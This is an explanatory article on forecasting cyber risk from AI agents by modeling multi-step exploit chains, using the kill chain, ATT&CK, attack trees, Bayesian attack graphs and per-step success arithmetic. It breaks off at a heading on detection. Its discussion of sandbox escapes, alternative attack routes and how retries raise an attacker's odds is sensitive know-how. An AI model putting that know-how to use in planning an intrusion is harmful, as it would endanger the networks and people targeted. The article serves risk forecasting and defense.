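# Modeling multi-step exploit chains to forecast cyber risk from AI agents

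## What an exploit chain is and why forecasters count its steps

An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits in which each one gives the attacker the access needed for the next. Attackers build chains because modern browsers, phones and operating systems have several layers of protection, and a flaw in one layer seldom gets an attacker past the others. People who forecast cyber risk from artificial intelligence (AI) study chains because a serious attack takes several steps that must all work. They can infer little from an AI system's success rate at one step unless they also know how many other steps there are and how the steps depend on each other.

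### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The definitions in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *vulnerability* also include weaknesses in an organization's security procedures and internal controls. In this wider sense, a help desk that resets passwords for anyone who phones has a vulnerability, even if all its software works as designed. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A flaw can exist in a program for years without anyone writing an exploit for it.

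When a software maker learns of a flaw, it normally repairs it with a patch. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, defines a zero-day as a vulnerability that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public. An n-day is a vulnerability that already has a patch, so attackers who use n-days rely on machines whose owners have not installed the patch.

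NIST defines a zero-day attack as one on a "previously unknown" vulnerability, while Google's definition depends on whether a patch was available. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, describe an e-mail that their employer, the US defense company Lockheed Martin, detected on March 3, 2009. Its attachment exploited a flaw in Adobe's PDF software that Adobe had documented on February 19 but did not patch until March 10. The attack was therefore a zero-day by Google's definition but not by NIST's. The patch date is probably more useful for forecasting, since it is the first day on which an ordinary user could have installed a fix.

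N-days are a large part of the problem. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, examined 138 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, attackers first exploited 97 of them as zero-days and 41 as n-days. Attackers were most likely to exploit the n-days within a month of the patch, and had exploited nearly all of them within six months. These counts cover only the first use of each flaw. A zero-day becomes an n-day once the patch is out, and attackers can keep using it against unpatched machines long afterwards.

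### Why one flaw is rarely enough

Web browsers run code written by strangers. The rendering engine, which runs this code and turns the contents of a web page into what appears on the screen, is large and complicated. Chromium's *Multi-process Architecture*, a design document from the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, says it is "nearly impossible" to build a rendering engine that is perfectly secure. According to the document, a single bug in the engine or a plug-in could crash the whole browser and every open tab in the browsers of around 2006.

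Chromium's designers therefore planned for failures in the engine. They ran it in separate processes, each inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach. The sandbox can restrict the code's access to files, the display and the user's input, and can make it go through another part of the browser to reach the network. The Chromium Blog's *Security Architecture* (2008) describes the aim as preventing a malicious site that has already exploited a bug from installing software automatically or reading confidential files on the hard drive. Firefox works on the same principle. Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model* describes running untrusted content in a process with few rights, so that an attacker who takes over that process does not also gain control of the rest of the system.

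The kernel, the core of the operating system, sits below the browser and controls what every other program may access. On Android phones, it also enforces the sandbox around each app. Android's *Application Sandbox* explains that breaking out of this sandbox on a properly configured device generally requires compromising the kernel. It adds that no individual protection is invulnerable, so Android uses several to prevent a single vulnerability from being enough to compromise the operating system or other apps.

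An attacker who wants full control of a device through its browser typically has three stages to get through:

1. Code execution in the browser. A web page makes the rendering engine run the attacker's code, which is still inside the sandbox.
2. Sandbox escape. The code gets out of the restricted process and can reach more of the device.
3. Privilege escalation. The code moves from limited rights to greater ones, up to full control.

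Real chains follow this plan loosely. In October 2020 Project Zero, a Google team that studies zero-days, found about two dozen websites that sent visitors to two servers that hosted exploits. Stone (2021) sorted what the team collected under the same three headings. The table below gives only the number of vulnerabilities at each stage.

| Target | Code execution in browser | Sandbox escape | Privilege escalation |
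|---|---|---|---|
| iOS, Safari | 1 zero-day | not needed | 2 zero-days |
| Windows, Chrome | 1 zero-day | not needed | 1 zero-day |
| Android, Chrome | 1 zero-day | 1 zero-day | unknown |
| Android, Samsung's browser | 1 zero-day | 1 n-day | unknown |
| Android, Chrome (later exploit) | 1 zero-day | unknown | unknown |

The entries add up to nine zero-days, but only seven were distinct, because the same browser flaw was used against Windows and both Android browsers. Two of the chains needed no separate sandbox escape, and the iOS attack used two vulnerabilities for one stage. Stages, exploits and vulnerabilities are therefore three different counts, and a forecaster has to know which one a source is reporting.

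One of the servers went offline before the team could collect the last stage of the Android chains, and Stone listed only the Windows chain as full. Because captured examples can be missing stages, as with the unknown cells, estimates of chain length based on them will tend to be too low.

After a patch closed the browser flaw that most of the chains shared, the operators switched the server that was still running to a new zero-day for the same stage. Google Project Zero (2021) had already noticed this flexibility in an earlier campaign by the same actor, which the team discovered in early 2020. Those chains combined zero-days for Chrome and Windows with n-days for older versions of Android, and their parts were modular and interchangeable. The team believed that groups of experts had designed and built them. By Stone's count, the actor used at least 11 zero-days across the two campaigns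 in less than a year. Few attackers can afford that many, and this expense has long been part of the protection that layered defenses provide.

The length of the chain an attacker needs also depends on the attacker's goal. Charrier and colleagues report that in 2025 some attackers chained more vulnerabilities than before, in several cases three or more, to get into well-protected parts of mobile devices. Others used only one vulnerability and settled for less access, such as the access that one application already had.

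### From one device to a whole network

An attacker who has full control of one laptop usually still needs to reach another machine, such as the one that holds the customer database or runs the factory controls. An intrusion chain is the whole sequence of steps across a network, from first access to the attacker's objective. It may contain one exploit chain, several, or none if stolen passwords are enough.

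The best-known list of its stages comes from the Lockheed Martin paper. Hutchins and colleagues took the phrase "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, where it covers the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage, and proposed seven stages for intrusions:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs an exploit and a remote-access program into something deliverable, such as a document.
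3. Delivery: the package reaches the victim, for example by e-mail, through a website or on a USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine.
5. Installation: a backdoor, meaning a hidden way back in, gives the attacker lasting access.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine opens a channel to a server that the attacker runs.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals data, damages it, or moves on to other machines.

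The whole three-stage browser chain fits inside the fourth item, so even after an AI system manages an impressive exploit, most of the intrusion may still lie ahead. Exploitation doesn't always require a software flaw, because an attacker can instead trick a user into running the code.

The authors drew a hopeful conclusion for defenders from the chain structure: "just one mitigation breaks the chain." Their evidence came from March 2009, when Lockheed Martin received the PDF e-mail mentioned above, a similar one the next day, and a third on March 23 carrying a PowerPoint file. The third used a zero-day, the hardest part of the chain to obtain, which neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. The defenders still stopped the intrusion at delivery because the attackers had kept the same backdoor and had again sent their mail through an internet address used on March 4.

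This is one company's account of three attempts by one adversary. Blocking a step defeats an attempt only if every available route passes through that step and the attacker has no replacement for it. The actor that Project Zero tracked did have a replacement. Hutchins and colleagues knew that such groups return repeatedly. They argue that attackers reuse tools to save money, and that a defender who learns from each attempt raises attackers' costs by forcing them to change more and more of the chain. When an attacker has several possible routes, a single line of stages is too simple, so analysts draw a graph instead.

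The other common vocabulary is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior maintained by MITRE, a US not-for-profit research organization. It grew out of exercises in which one MITRE team imitated known attackers on a live part of the company's network while another tried to detect them. In *MITRE ATT&CK*, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) place the catalog at a level of detail between the kill chain and databases of exploits. They consider the kill chain too general to describe individual actions, and they say exploit databases describe code in detail but contain almost nothing on when or why an attacker would use it.

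ATT&CK's two main kinds of entry are tactics and techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". For example, getting a first foothold in a network is a tactic, and phishing is one technique for it. Unlike the kill chain's phases, ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may skip some of them, because the attacker's immediate goals change along the way.

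The first public version of MITRE's ATT&CK, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques under 15 tactics, with 479 narrower sub-techniques, in the October 2026 version for company networks. Part of this growth comes from redrawn categories, so it does not mean that attacks have become longer. For example, the original model treated gathering data inside the network as part of smuggling it out, and MITRE later split the two. An analyst who treats each tactic as a step would have counted these activities as one step before the split and two after it, even if the attack was identical. Any forecast that depends on the number of steps therefore also depends on how the steps are defined.

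The catalog is also not a reliable source of probabilities. Strom and colleagues draw mostly on publicly reported incidents and acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. A long list of groups using a technique shows that it has worked, but the catalog doesn't record how often it failed.

### What changes when an AI agent carries the chain

An AI agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools such as a command line. A person sets a goal. The model produces a command, software executes it, and the model uses the result to produce the next command. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time or budget.

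The 2011 kill chain assumed a human operator. Hutchins and colleagues noted that advanced attackers' malware needed manual interaction, and wrote that intruders get their "hands on the keyboard" at the sixth stage. A tool that helps with a single step saves an expert some time, but the expert still has to notice failures, try other approaches and remember what the last machine revealed. An agent working alone has to do all of this itself. A weakness at any step can end the run, and the chances of success at successive steps multiply. For example, a hypothetical agent with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish a ten-step chain only about one time in three.

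An agent that completes a chain only occasionally can still be useful to an attacker, who can run it again on the next target without assembling a team of experts for each attempt. The need to complete many steps has helped limit elaborate attacks to well-funded groups. Whether it continues to do so depends on how reliable agents become at each step and how much each retry costs.

Attackers have already used AI for some steps in the chain. Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had, for the first time, caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK added an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Charrier and colleagues expected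 attackers in 2026 to use AI to speed up reconnaissance, vulnerability discovery and exploit development. These steps all come early in an intrusion, so speeding them up produces more attempts but does not by itself get an attacker from the first compromised machine to the database.

Forecasters distinguish two probabilities. The per-step success rate is the probability that a step succeeds, given that all earlier steps succeeded. The chain success rate is the probability that every required step succeeds in one attempt. How do the per-step rates combine into the chain rate? And which step should defenders break first, when the attacker may have a spare exploit or another route?

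## How attack trees and attack graphs represent an attack

Attack trees and attack graphs are diagrams that show which steps an attacker must complete and which steps can stand in for one another. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and breaks it into smaller requirements. An attack graph usually starts from a description of a particular network and shows how each piece of access makes further steps possible. Analysts who put a success probability on each step can use either diagram to calculate the attacker's chance of reaching the goal.

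### Attack trees

Attack trees resemble fault trees, which engineers use to work out how a system could fail. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, popularized them in computer security with the example of a physical safe. The goal, opening the safe, is the root at the top of the tree. The four nodes below it are ways to reach that goal: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. The analyst splits these into smaller steps until the branches end in leaves, which are actions that need no further breakdown.

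An attacker needs only one branch at an OR node, as with the four ways to open the safe, but needs every branch at an AND node. For example, a thief who wants to overhear the combination has to listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

The analyst gives each leaf a value and works upward. If the values are costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the necessary bribe to $80,000, the cheapest attack costs $60,000, because the thief can switch to a different branch. An owner who looked only at the bribe would think the pay rise had added $60,000 to the cost of the cheapest attack, when it had added $40,000.

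Success probability is another value that Schneier suggests. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, applies the idea to weapon systems and uses the standard formulas. For branches with success probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, they are:

- AND node: p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR node: p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula subtracts the chance that every branch fails from 1. With branch probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, an AND node has a probability of 0.1 and an OR node has a probability of 0.6.

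Both formulas assume that the branches are independent, meaning that success or failure on one doesn't change the chances on another. The AND formula still works for dependent steps if each p is a per-step success rate, the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. One AND node in Bryant's tree for a hypothetical drone works this way. The attacker has a 0.01 chance of controlling a device on the drone's internal data link and a 0.45 chance of sending a false navigation message from it. The second number only makes sense for an attacker who already controls the device, so the chance of doing both is 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.0045.

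The OR formula has no equally simple fix. Two routes into a network often fail for the same reason, such as an alert security team that watches both. The formula then overstates the attacker's chances, because it assumes that the failure of the first route doesn't make the second less likely to succeed.

### Attack graphs

Trees become awkward when an attacker moves around a network. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, Swiler and Phillips (1998) noted that fault trees cannot represent repeated attempts or an attacker who leaves a machine and later returns to it with greater rights. The scanning tools of the time listed the flaws on each machine but did not show how an attacker might combine them.

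Swiler and Phillips of Sandia National Laboratories proposed a graph instead. Each node is a stage of the attack, described by the machines the attacker has reached, the attacker's rights on them, and any changes made so far. Each arrow is an action that leads from one stage to another. A path from the start to the goal is an intrusion chain, which can be one that nobody has seen before because the software combines steps from different known attacks.

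Their system needs three inputs. A configuration file describes the machines, their software and the connections between them. Attack templates describe known types of attack step and the conditions each requires. An attacker profile lists the attacker's tools and skills. By changing only the profile, an analyst can see which attacks a novice could carry out and which require a well-funded group. A forecaster could represent some kinds of AI assistance in the same way, by giving the novice a few of the expert's skills. An AI system that finds new flaws is harder to represent, because the analyst would have to write templates for steps that nobody knows about yet.

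Each arrow carries a cost or a success probability. The analyst can find the lowest-cost attack with the same algorithms that find the shortest route on a road map. If the steps are independent, these algorithms can also find the attack most likely to succeed. Because the algorithms add lengths but probabilities must be multiplied, the analyst gives each arrow a length of −log p, which makes the shortest path the one most likely to succeed. Swiler and Phillips recommended looking at all the near-best paths, since the numbers on the arrows are estimates. The success probability of the best path is also only a lower bound on the attacker's overall chance, because the attacker may succeed by another path after this one fails.

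### Keeping the graph small

Building attack graphs by hand is slow and error-prone. Sheyner and colleagues automated the work in a 2002 paper, reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004). They used a model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach and reports any that break a given rule. Their rule was that an intruder never gains full control of a particular machine without being noticed. Each way of breaking the rule is an attack, and the finished graph contains every attack that the model of the network allows.

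Each node in this graph describes the state of the whole network, so the graph grows very quickly. A network described by n yes-or-no facts has 2ⁿ possible states. Sheyner's first example had two target machines behind a firewall and took 91 bits to describe. Only 101 of the 2⁹¹ possible states were reachable, and the tool ran in about five seconds. The team then added two machines, four types of attack step and several flaws. The description grew to 229 bits, the number of reachable states rose to 6,190, and the graph took two hours to build.

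Much of this growth is repetition. If an attacker can take ten unrelated steps in any order, a state-based graph needs a separate node for each combination of completed steps, or 1,024 nodes. The graph then has 3,628,800 paths from start to finish, one for each order, and they all contain the same ten steps.

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, also 2002) avoided the repetition by assuming that attackers never lose access they have gained and that no step gets in the way of another. Under this assumption, called monotonicity, the order of steps doesn't matter, and the analyst only needs to record whether the attacker can ever obtain each piece of access. The software marks everything the attacker can gain in one step, then everything those gains make possible, and so on until it finds nothing new. It never removes a mark, so the number of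 rounds cannot exceed the number of pieces of access. Sheyner's graph of the larger network had 5,948 nodes, while the monotonic version needs at most 229, one for each bit in the description.

The assumption that no attack step undoes the conditions for another is not strictly true. Some steps use up a resource that another step needs, and some attackers close the hole through which they entered. Ammann and colleagues argue that a clever attacker can usually work around such conflicts. Their research center had spent more than a year encoding attack steps and had not found a case that fit the assumption worse than these. They left out a more important exception, that defenders may catch the attacker and cut off access. A monotonic graph therefore shows what an attacker could eventually reach if nobody intervened. It probably overstates the risk to defenders who monitor their networks well,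 especially from slow or noisy attackers.

*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) builds on MulVAL, a network analysis program. Each node in its logical attack graphs is a single statement, such as "the attacker can run code on the web server." MulVAL uses general rules to derive new statements from old ones. Under one rule, for example, an attacker can run code on a machine if the machine offers a service with a suitable flaw and the attacker can reach that service over the network. Each use of a rule is an AND node, because all its conditions must hold. A statement that several rules can produce is an OR node. A logical attack graph is therefore close to Schneier's tree, except that software builds it from data and different branches can share a node.

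None of MulVAL's rules involves more than two machines, so the graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines. Ou and colleagues found that Sheyner's tool produced a graph with 10 million edges for a network of 10 machines with five flaws each. Their own tool handled 1,000 fully connected machines on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory.

An attack graph tool takes in an inventory of machines and services, a list of known flaws, and a record of which machines can reach which others. A vulnerability scanner normally supplies the list of flaws, and the firewall rules determine much of the reachability. The tool then works out what access an attacker could gain and which facts each gain depends on. To decide what to fix, defenders can delete a flaw or a connection from the input and see which attacks disappear.

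### Bayesian attack graphs

A logical graph shows whether an attack is possible but not how likely it is to succeed. *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray, 2012) added probabilities by treating the graph as a Bayesian network. Each node in such a network has a table that gives its probability for every combination of states of its parents, the nodes whose arrows lead into it.

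The tables use the two formulas from attack trees, but only for one step at a time. At an AND node, the probability is zero if the attacker lacks any of the parents, and otherwise the product of the step probabilities. At an OR node, it is zero if the attacker has none of the parents, and otherwise the OR formula applies to the parents the attacker has. To get a node's overall probability, the software multiplies each entry in its table by the probability of the combination of parents it covers, then adds the results.

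The following example, with invented numbers, has six nodes. An attacker outside a company's network needs a foothold on an office computer. From there, the attacker can reach the customer database through either of two servers.

| Node | Probability |
|---|---|
| Attacker outside the network | 1 |
| Foothold on an office computer | 0.4 |
| Control of server A | 0.5 with the foothold, 0 without it |
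| Control of server B | 0.5 with the foothold, 0 without it |
| Access to the database | 1 with either server, 0 with neither |
| Alert on the office computer | 0.9 with a foothold, 0.1 without one |

Once the attacker has the foothold, the attempts on the two servers are independent. Each path to the database has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. An analyst who treated the two paths as independent would use the OR formula and get 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.

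This answer is wrong because both paths need the same foothold, so both fail if the attacker doesn't get it. The correct method counts the foothold's probability only once. Given the foothold, the attacker has a 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 chance of controlling at least one server, so the chance of reaching the database is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

The error grows with the number of paths. With ten servers like A and B, the mistaken method gives 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. The true figure is just under 0.40, and adding servers can't raise it above 0.40 because the attacker gets the foothold only 40% of the time. At an AND node, the same mistake makes the attack look harder than it is. If the attacker needed both servers, multiplying the two path probabilities would give 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The correct answer is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10, because the attacker has to gain the foothold only once.

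The smallest example in the paper by Poolsappasit and colleagues has the same shape, with two paths that start from one remote attacker. They calculate a 61% chance that the attacker takes over the target machine. Treating the paths as independent would give about 69%.

Bayesian networks also let defenders update their estimates when new evidence arrives. Before any alert, there is a 0.4 chance that the attacker controls the office computer. An alert goes off with probability 0.9 if the attacker controls it and 0.1 if not, so the chance of a true alert is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the chance of a false alarm is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. After an alert, the chance that the attacker controls the computer rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.86, and the chance that the attacker reaches the database rises from 0.30 to 0.64. If the initial chance of control had been 1%, the same alert would have raised it only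 to about 8%. The result depends heavily on the starting estimate, which in the 2012 model is the administrator's subjective judgment.

Evidence about one branch can also change the probabilities on another. If the defenders confirm that the attacker controls server A, the attacker must have the foothold. The chance that the attacker also controls server B therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.5, even though no arrow connects the servers. An analyst who treated the paths as independent would leave it at 0.2.

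The independence error can recur when several pieces of evidence arrive together, because Poolsappasit and colleagues' formula for this case treats them as mutually independent. If the defenders in the example confirmed that both servers were compromised, the formula would put the probability of the foothold at 0.25 × 0.4 ÷ 0.04 = 2.5, which is impossible. Dividing by the true joint probability of 0.10 gives the correct answer, 1. In *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues observe that earlier researchers focused on turning attack graphs into Bayesian networks and paid less attention to analyzing them, and they propose efficient algorithms for exact calculation.

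### Where the probabilities come from

Correct arithmetic is of little use if the step probabilities are wrong. Sheyner's team arbitrarily assigned detection probabilities between 0.2 and 0.95 to four types of step. They calculated that an intruder who always made the best choice had a 20% chance of reaching the goal unnoticed. This figure demonstrates the method but is not an estimate for any real network.

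Poolsappasit and colleagues took their probabilities from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws on a scale from 0 to 10. They used three of its ratings: how close to the system the attacker has to be, how complicated the attack is, and how often the attacker has to log in. The probability of success is twice the product of the three:

Pr(success) = 2 × access vector × access complexity × authentication

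The result looks like a probability, but nobody derived it from counts of attempts and successes. It may still rank flaws sensibly, since a flaw that an attacker can use from anywhere without logging in is probably easier to exploit than one that requires an account. But a ranking isn't enough to forecast a whole chain, because the calculation multiplies the actual numbers. The formula also has no term for the attacker, so it gives an expert, a novice and an AI agent the same probability. CVSS rates the availability of exploit tools separately, but the formula omits that rating, so publishing a working exploit would not change the result.

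Severity is also a poor guide to what attackers do. In *A probabilistic cost-benefit analysis approach for cyberattack path evaluation* (2025), Zhang, Zio and colleagues note that attackers use only a small share of the flaws that look dangerous in theory and leave many severe ones alone. The paper's model multiplies each flaw's technical exploitability by the attacker's propensity to target it, estimated from the costs and benefits of the attack. The researchers run the model many times with varying inputs, including machines that are sometimes switched off, to show how uncertain the results are.

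The product that Zhang and colleagues calculate mixes how likely an attacker is to try a step with how likely the attempt is to work. AI could affect the two differently. For example, a cheap agent might try many flaws that human attackers ignore, yet be no better at exploiting them. Bryant's trees separate the two. Their numbers apply only to attacks that an adversary has decided to attempt, and intelligence experts have to judge how likely that decision is.

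Bryant considers the leaf probabilities perhaps the hardest part of the process and prefers historical data where they exist. For the chance that an insider leaks information, Bryant uses a study that found 83 confirmed cases between 1985 and 2017 in a US military and civilian workforce of two to three million. Bryant estimates the chance for any one person at about one in a million, then raises it to one in 100,000 by assuming that investigators catch only a tenth of spies. For 200 drone operators, this gives a probability of 0.002. This is a yearly rate, because 83 cases over 33 years come to about one per million people per year. Other leaves in the same tree give the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so an analyst who combines these numbers needs to choose one time period for all of them.

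Where there are no data, Bryant builds simple statistical models from expert surveys and uses direct expert judgment as a last resort. One survey asked security testers 45 questions about the chance of a successful attack under different conditions. An earlier version with more factors would have needed 720 questions, which was impractical. Bryant also prefers ranges to single numbers. An expert who would otherwise say 7% might give 1% to 15%, and a computer can use the whole range in the tree's calculations.

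### How well attack graphs predict attacks

Sommestad and Sandström (2015) believed that *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* was the first study to compare such a tool's output with what attackers managed to do. They set up 199 virtual machines in the networks of eight fictitious organizations, scanned them for flaws, and gave the results to MulVAL, which found 495,360 attack paths. Two teams of Swedish government and military security specialists then attacked the networks for two days in November 2012, using only public tools and known exploits. The table compares MulVAL's predictions about whether attackers could gain full control of each machine with what the teams achieved.

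| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers gained full control | Attackers did not | Share taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take over a machine when MulVAL had rated a takeover impossible as when it had rated one possible. Giving every machine the average chance of 20% would have produced better predictions than the graph did.

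All 34 misses involved flaws that the scanner had not reported. One of these flaws contributed to 24 of the 40 machine takeovers. A gap in the scanner's coverage can therefore cause many errors at once, and an analyst can't expect them to average out across a large network.

Even after Sommestad and Sandström added the flaws the scanner had missed, MulVAL correctly predicted only 7 of the 34. For the other 27, it predicted that the attacker could run code but only with limited rights, because its rules never granted full control for a remote exploit. Once they corrected the rules as well, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers. Counting any ability to run code as a success also caught all 40, but MulVAL then rated most of the machines that survived as vulnerable too.

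The 74 machines that MulVAL wrongly predicted would be compromised are weaker evidence against it. The attackers had only two days and rarely tried the reliable exploits on MulVAL's paths, so some might have been compromised in a longer test. The networks were also unusual, with badly outdated software and simulated users who opened every attachment. Sommestad and Sandström argue that old, well-known flaws should have made MulVAL's task easier. They expect similar tools to have the same weaknesses, and they attribute the errors mainly to the input data and how MulVAL interpreted that data. The test covered only yes-or-no predictions, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities in a Bayesian attack graph are accurate.

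A better scanner could have found the flaws in this test, since all of them were already public. But a scanner that works from a list of known flaws can't find zero-days, and this gap is large because most of the exploited vulnerabilities in Mandiant's 2023 sample began as zero-days. Poolsappasit and colleagues suggest partly addressing this by replacing the zeros in the tables with small positive numbers. In the example above, the attacker might have a 2% chance of reaching the database without either server, through a route missing from the model. The overall probability would rise only from 0.30 to 0.314. If the database were compromised, the defenders would put the chance that a server had been compromised first at about 96% instead of 100%. The 2% is still a guess, and an analyst would have to raise it if AI made new flaws easier to find.

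A decade after the Swedish test, Bryant still lists validation on complex real systems as future work. Bryant proposes that analysts write down their probabilities before a security test and compare many of them with the results. Numerical probabilities make this possible because testers can check whether attacks rated at 7% succeed about 7% of the time, a check they can't make for attacks rated "medium."

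## How step success rates combine over a long attack

If an attack requires every step and the attacker gets one try at each, its chance of success is the product of the per-step success rates. This is why long attacks usually fail, and why a modest improvement at each step can make them succeed far more often. The rule is easy to misuse because attackers can retry, defenders can catch them doing so, and a step may be harder in a long attack than in a test of that step alone.

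### The product rule

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts at a two-step attack. The first step works 80% of the time, so about 800 attempts get past it. The second step works in half of the attempts that reach it, so about 400 succeed, and the chain success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With more steps, the same reasoning gives:

P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This is the AND formula from attack trees, which also covers dependent steps when each p is the success rate at that step given that all earlier steps succeeded. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use it to model cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and point out that it is the chain rule of probability. If an analyst instead measures each step separately, from a fresh start, and multiplies those rates, the result is correct only if success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next.

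If every step has the same success rate p, the success rate of a chain of n steps is pⁿ. The table includes a 32-step chain because evaluators have tested AI agents on a simulated corporate attack of that length.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 72% |

Raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 95% makes a five-step attack about a third more likely to succeed, but a 32-step attack more than five times as likely. If the failure rate at every step is halved, the new success rate for the whole chain is roughly the square root of the old one.

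Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in complete attacks. If five successive AI models fail at 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% of steps, their success rates on a 32-step attack are 0.08%, 3%, 19%, 44% and 67%. An evaluator who gave each model ten attempts and recorded only complete attacks would probably see no successes from the first two models, since even the second would fail all ten attempts about 70% of the time, and would have little warning of the later models' higher success rates.

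Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task a model can complete. If the model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For a 50% chance of success, the task length H is about 7 steps at 90% per-step accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the error rate allows a task roughly ten times as long. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score by only 0.9 percentage points.

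Steps differ in difficulty, so their average success rate can be misleading. Five steps at 70% give a chain success rate of 17%. Four steps at 85% and one at 10% have the same average, but the chain succeeds only 5% of the time. Perfecting the four easy steps would raise this to just 10%, while raising the hard one to 70% would bring it to 37%. An AI system that is excellent at most of an attack may therefore add little risk if it can't do the hardest step.

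The steps in the model must also be the same size as the steps whose success rates were measured. If an analyst measures a 95% success rate on single actions but applies it to a list that groups 32 actions into 16 steps, the estimated chance of completing the attack rises from 19% to 44%, although the attack is the same. Counting an agent's turns, the rounds in which it issues commands and reads the results, isn't a reliable solution. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of turns largely reflects a model's habits. When agents were told their turn limit and stopped when they reached it, 94% of the computer-generated tasks they could solve needed no more than three turns. Huang and colleagues suggest counting only the turns that must happen in sequence because the agent needs one result to choose the next command.

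### Retries and shared causes of failure

An attacker who fails at a step can often try again. If a step works 70% of the time, at least one of two independent tries works with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Allowing a second try at each step raises the success rate of a five-step chain from 17% to 62%. An attacker who instead had to restart the whole chain after every failure would need five attempts at the chain to reach 60%.

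To retry the right step, the attacker has to know which one went wrong. This is often obvious, but an agent that misreads a result may keep acting on that misreading for a long time. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports a test of whether six AI models could find the step where an agent's run went wrong. No model was best on every type of task. On software engineering runs, the two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, identified the exact step less than 20% of the time.

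Retries also help much less when failures share a cause. Suppose a patch completely blocks the 70% step on 20% of targets. On the rest, each try works 87.5% of the time, so the overall success rate for a first try is still 70%. A second try raises it to only 79%. If patches at different steps are unrelated, allowing a second try at each step raises the five-step chain's success rate from 17% to 30%, instead of to 62%. Even unlimited retries can't take it above 0.8⁵, or 33%.

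Repeated runs of an AI agent on the same task appear to share many causes of failure. METR, a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, has run AI systems several times on each of its software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyzed the results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. If runs were independent and a system's chance of success depended only on the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, which probably explains part of the difference. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again than its average success rate suggests.

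Older automated attacks are an extreme case. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that worms and botnets usually all fail or all succeed against a given target because they repeat the same technique. AI agents could be more dangerous if they were creative enough to make each attempt different. In that case, the OR formula gives the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds:

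1 − (1 − P)ᴺ

where P is the chain success rate. An agent with a 3.4% chance of completing a 32-step attack would succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts about half the time. If all 20 depended on the same missing patch, the other 19 attempts would add nothing.

An alternative path is most useful when it fails for different reasons than the original method. In the example with the patch, suppose the attacker has a second way past each step, which works half the time whether or not the patch is there. Trying each route once gives a success rate of 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 per step and 44% for the chain, which is higher than the attacker could reach by repeating the original method any number of times.

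### How detection limits retries

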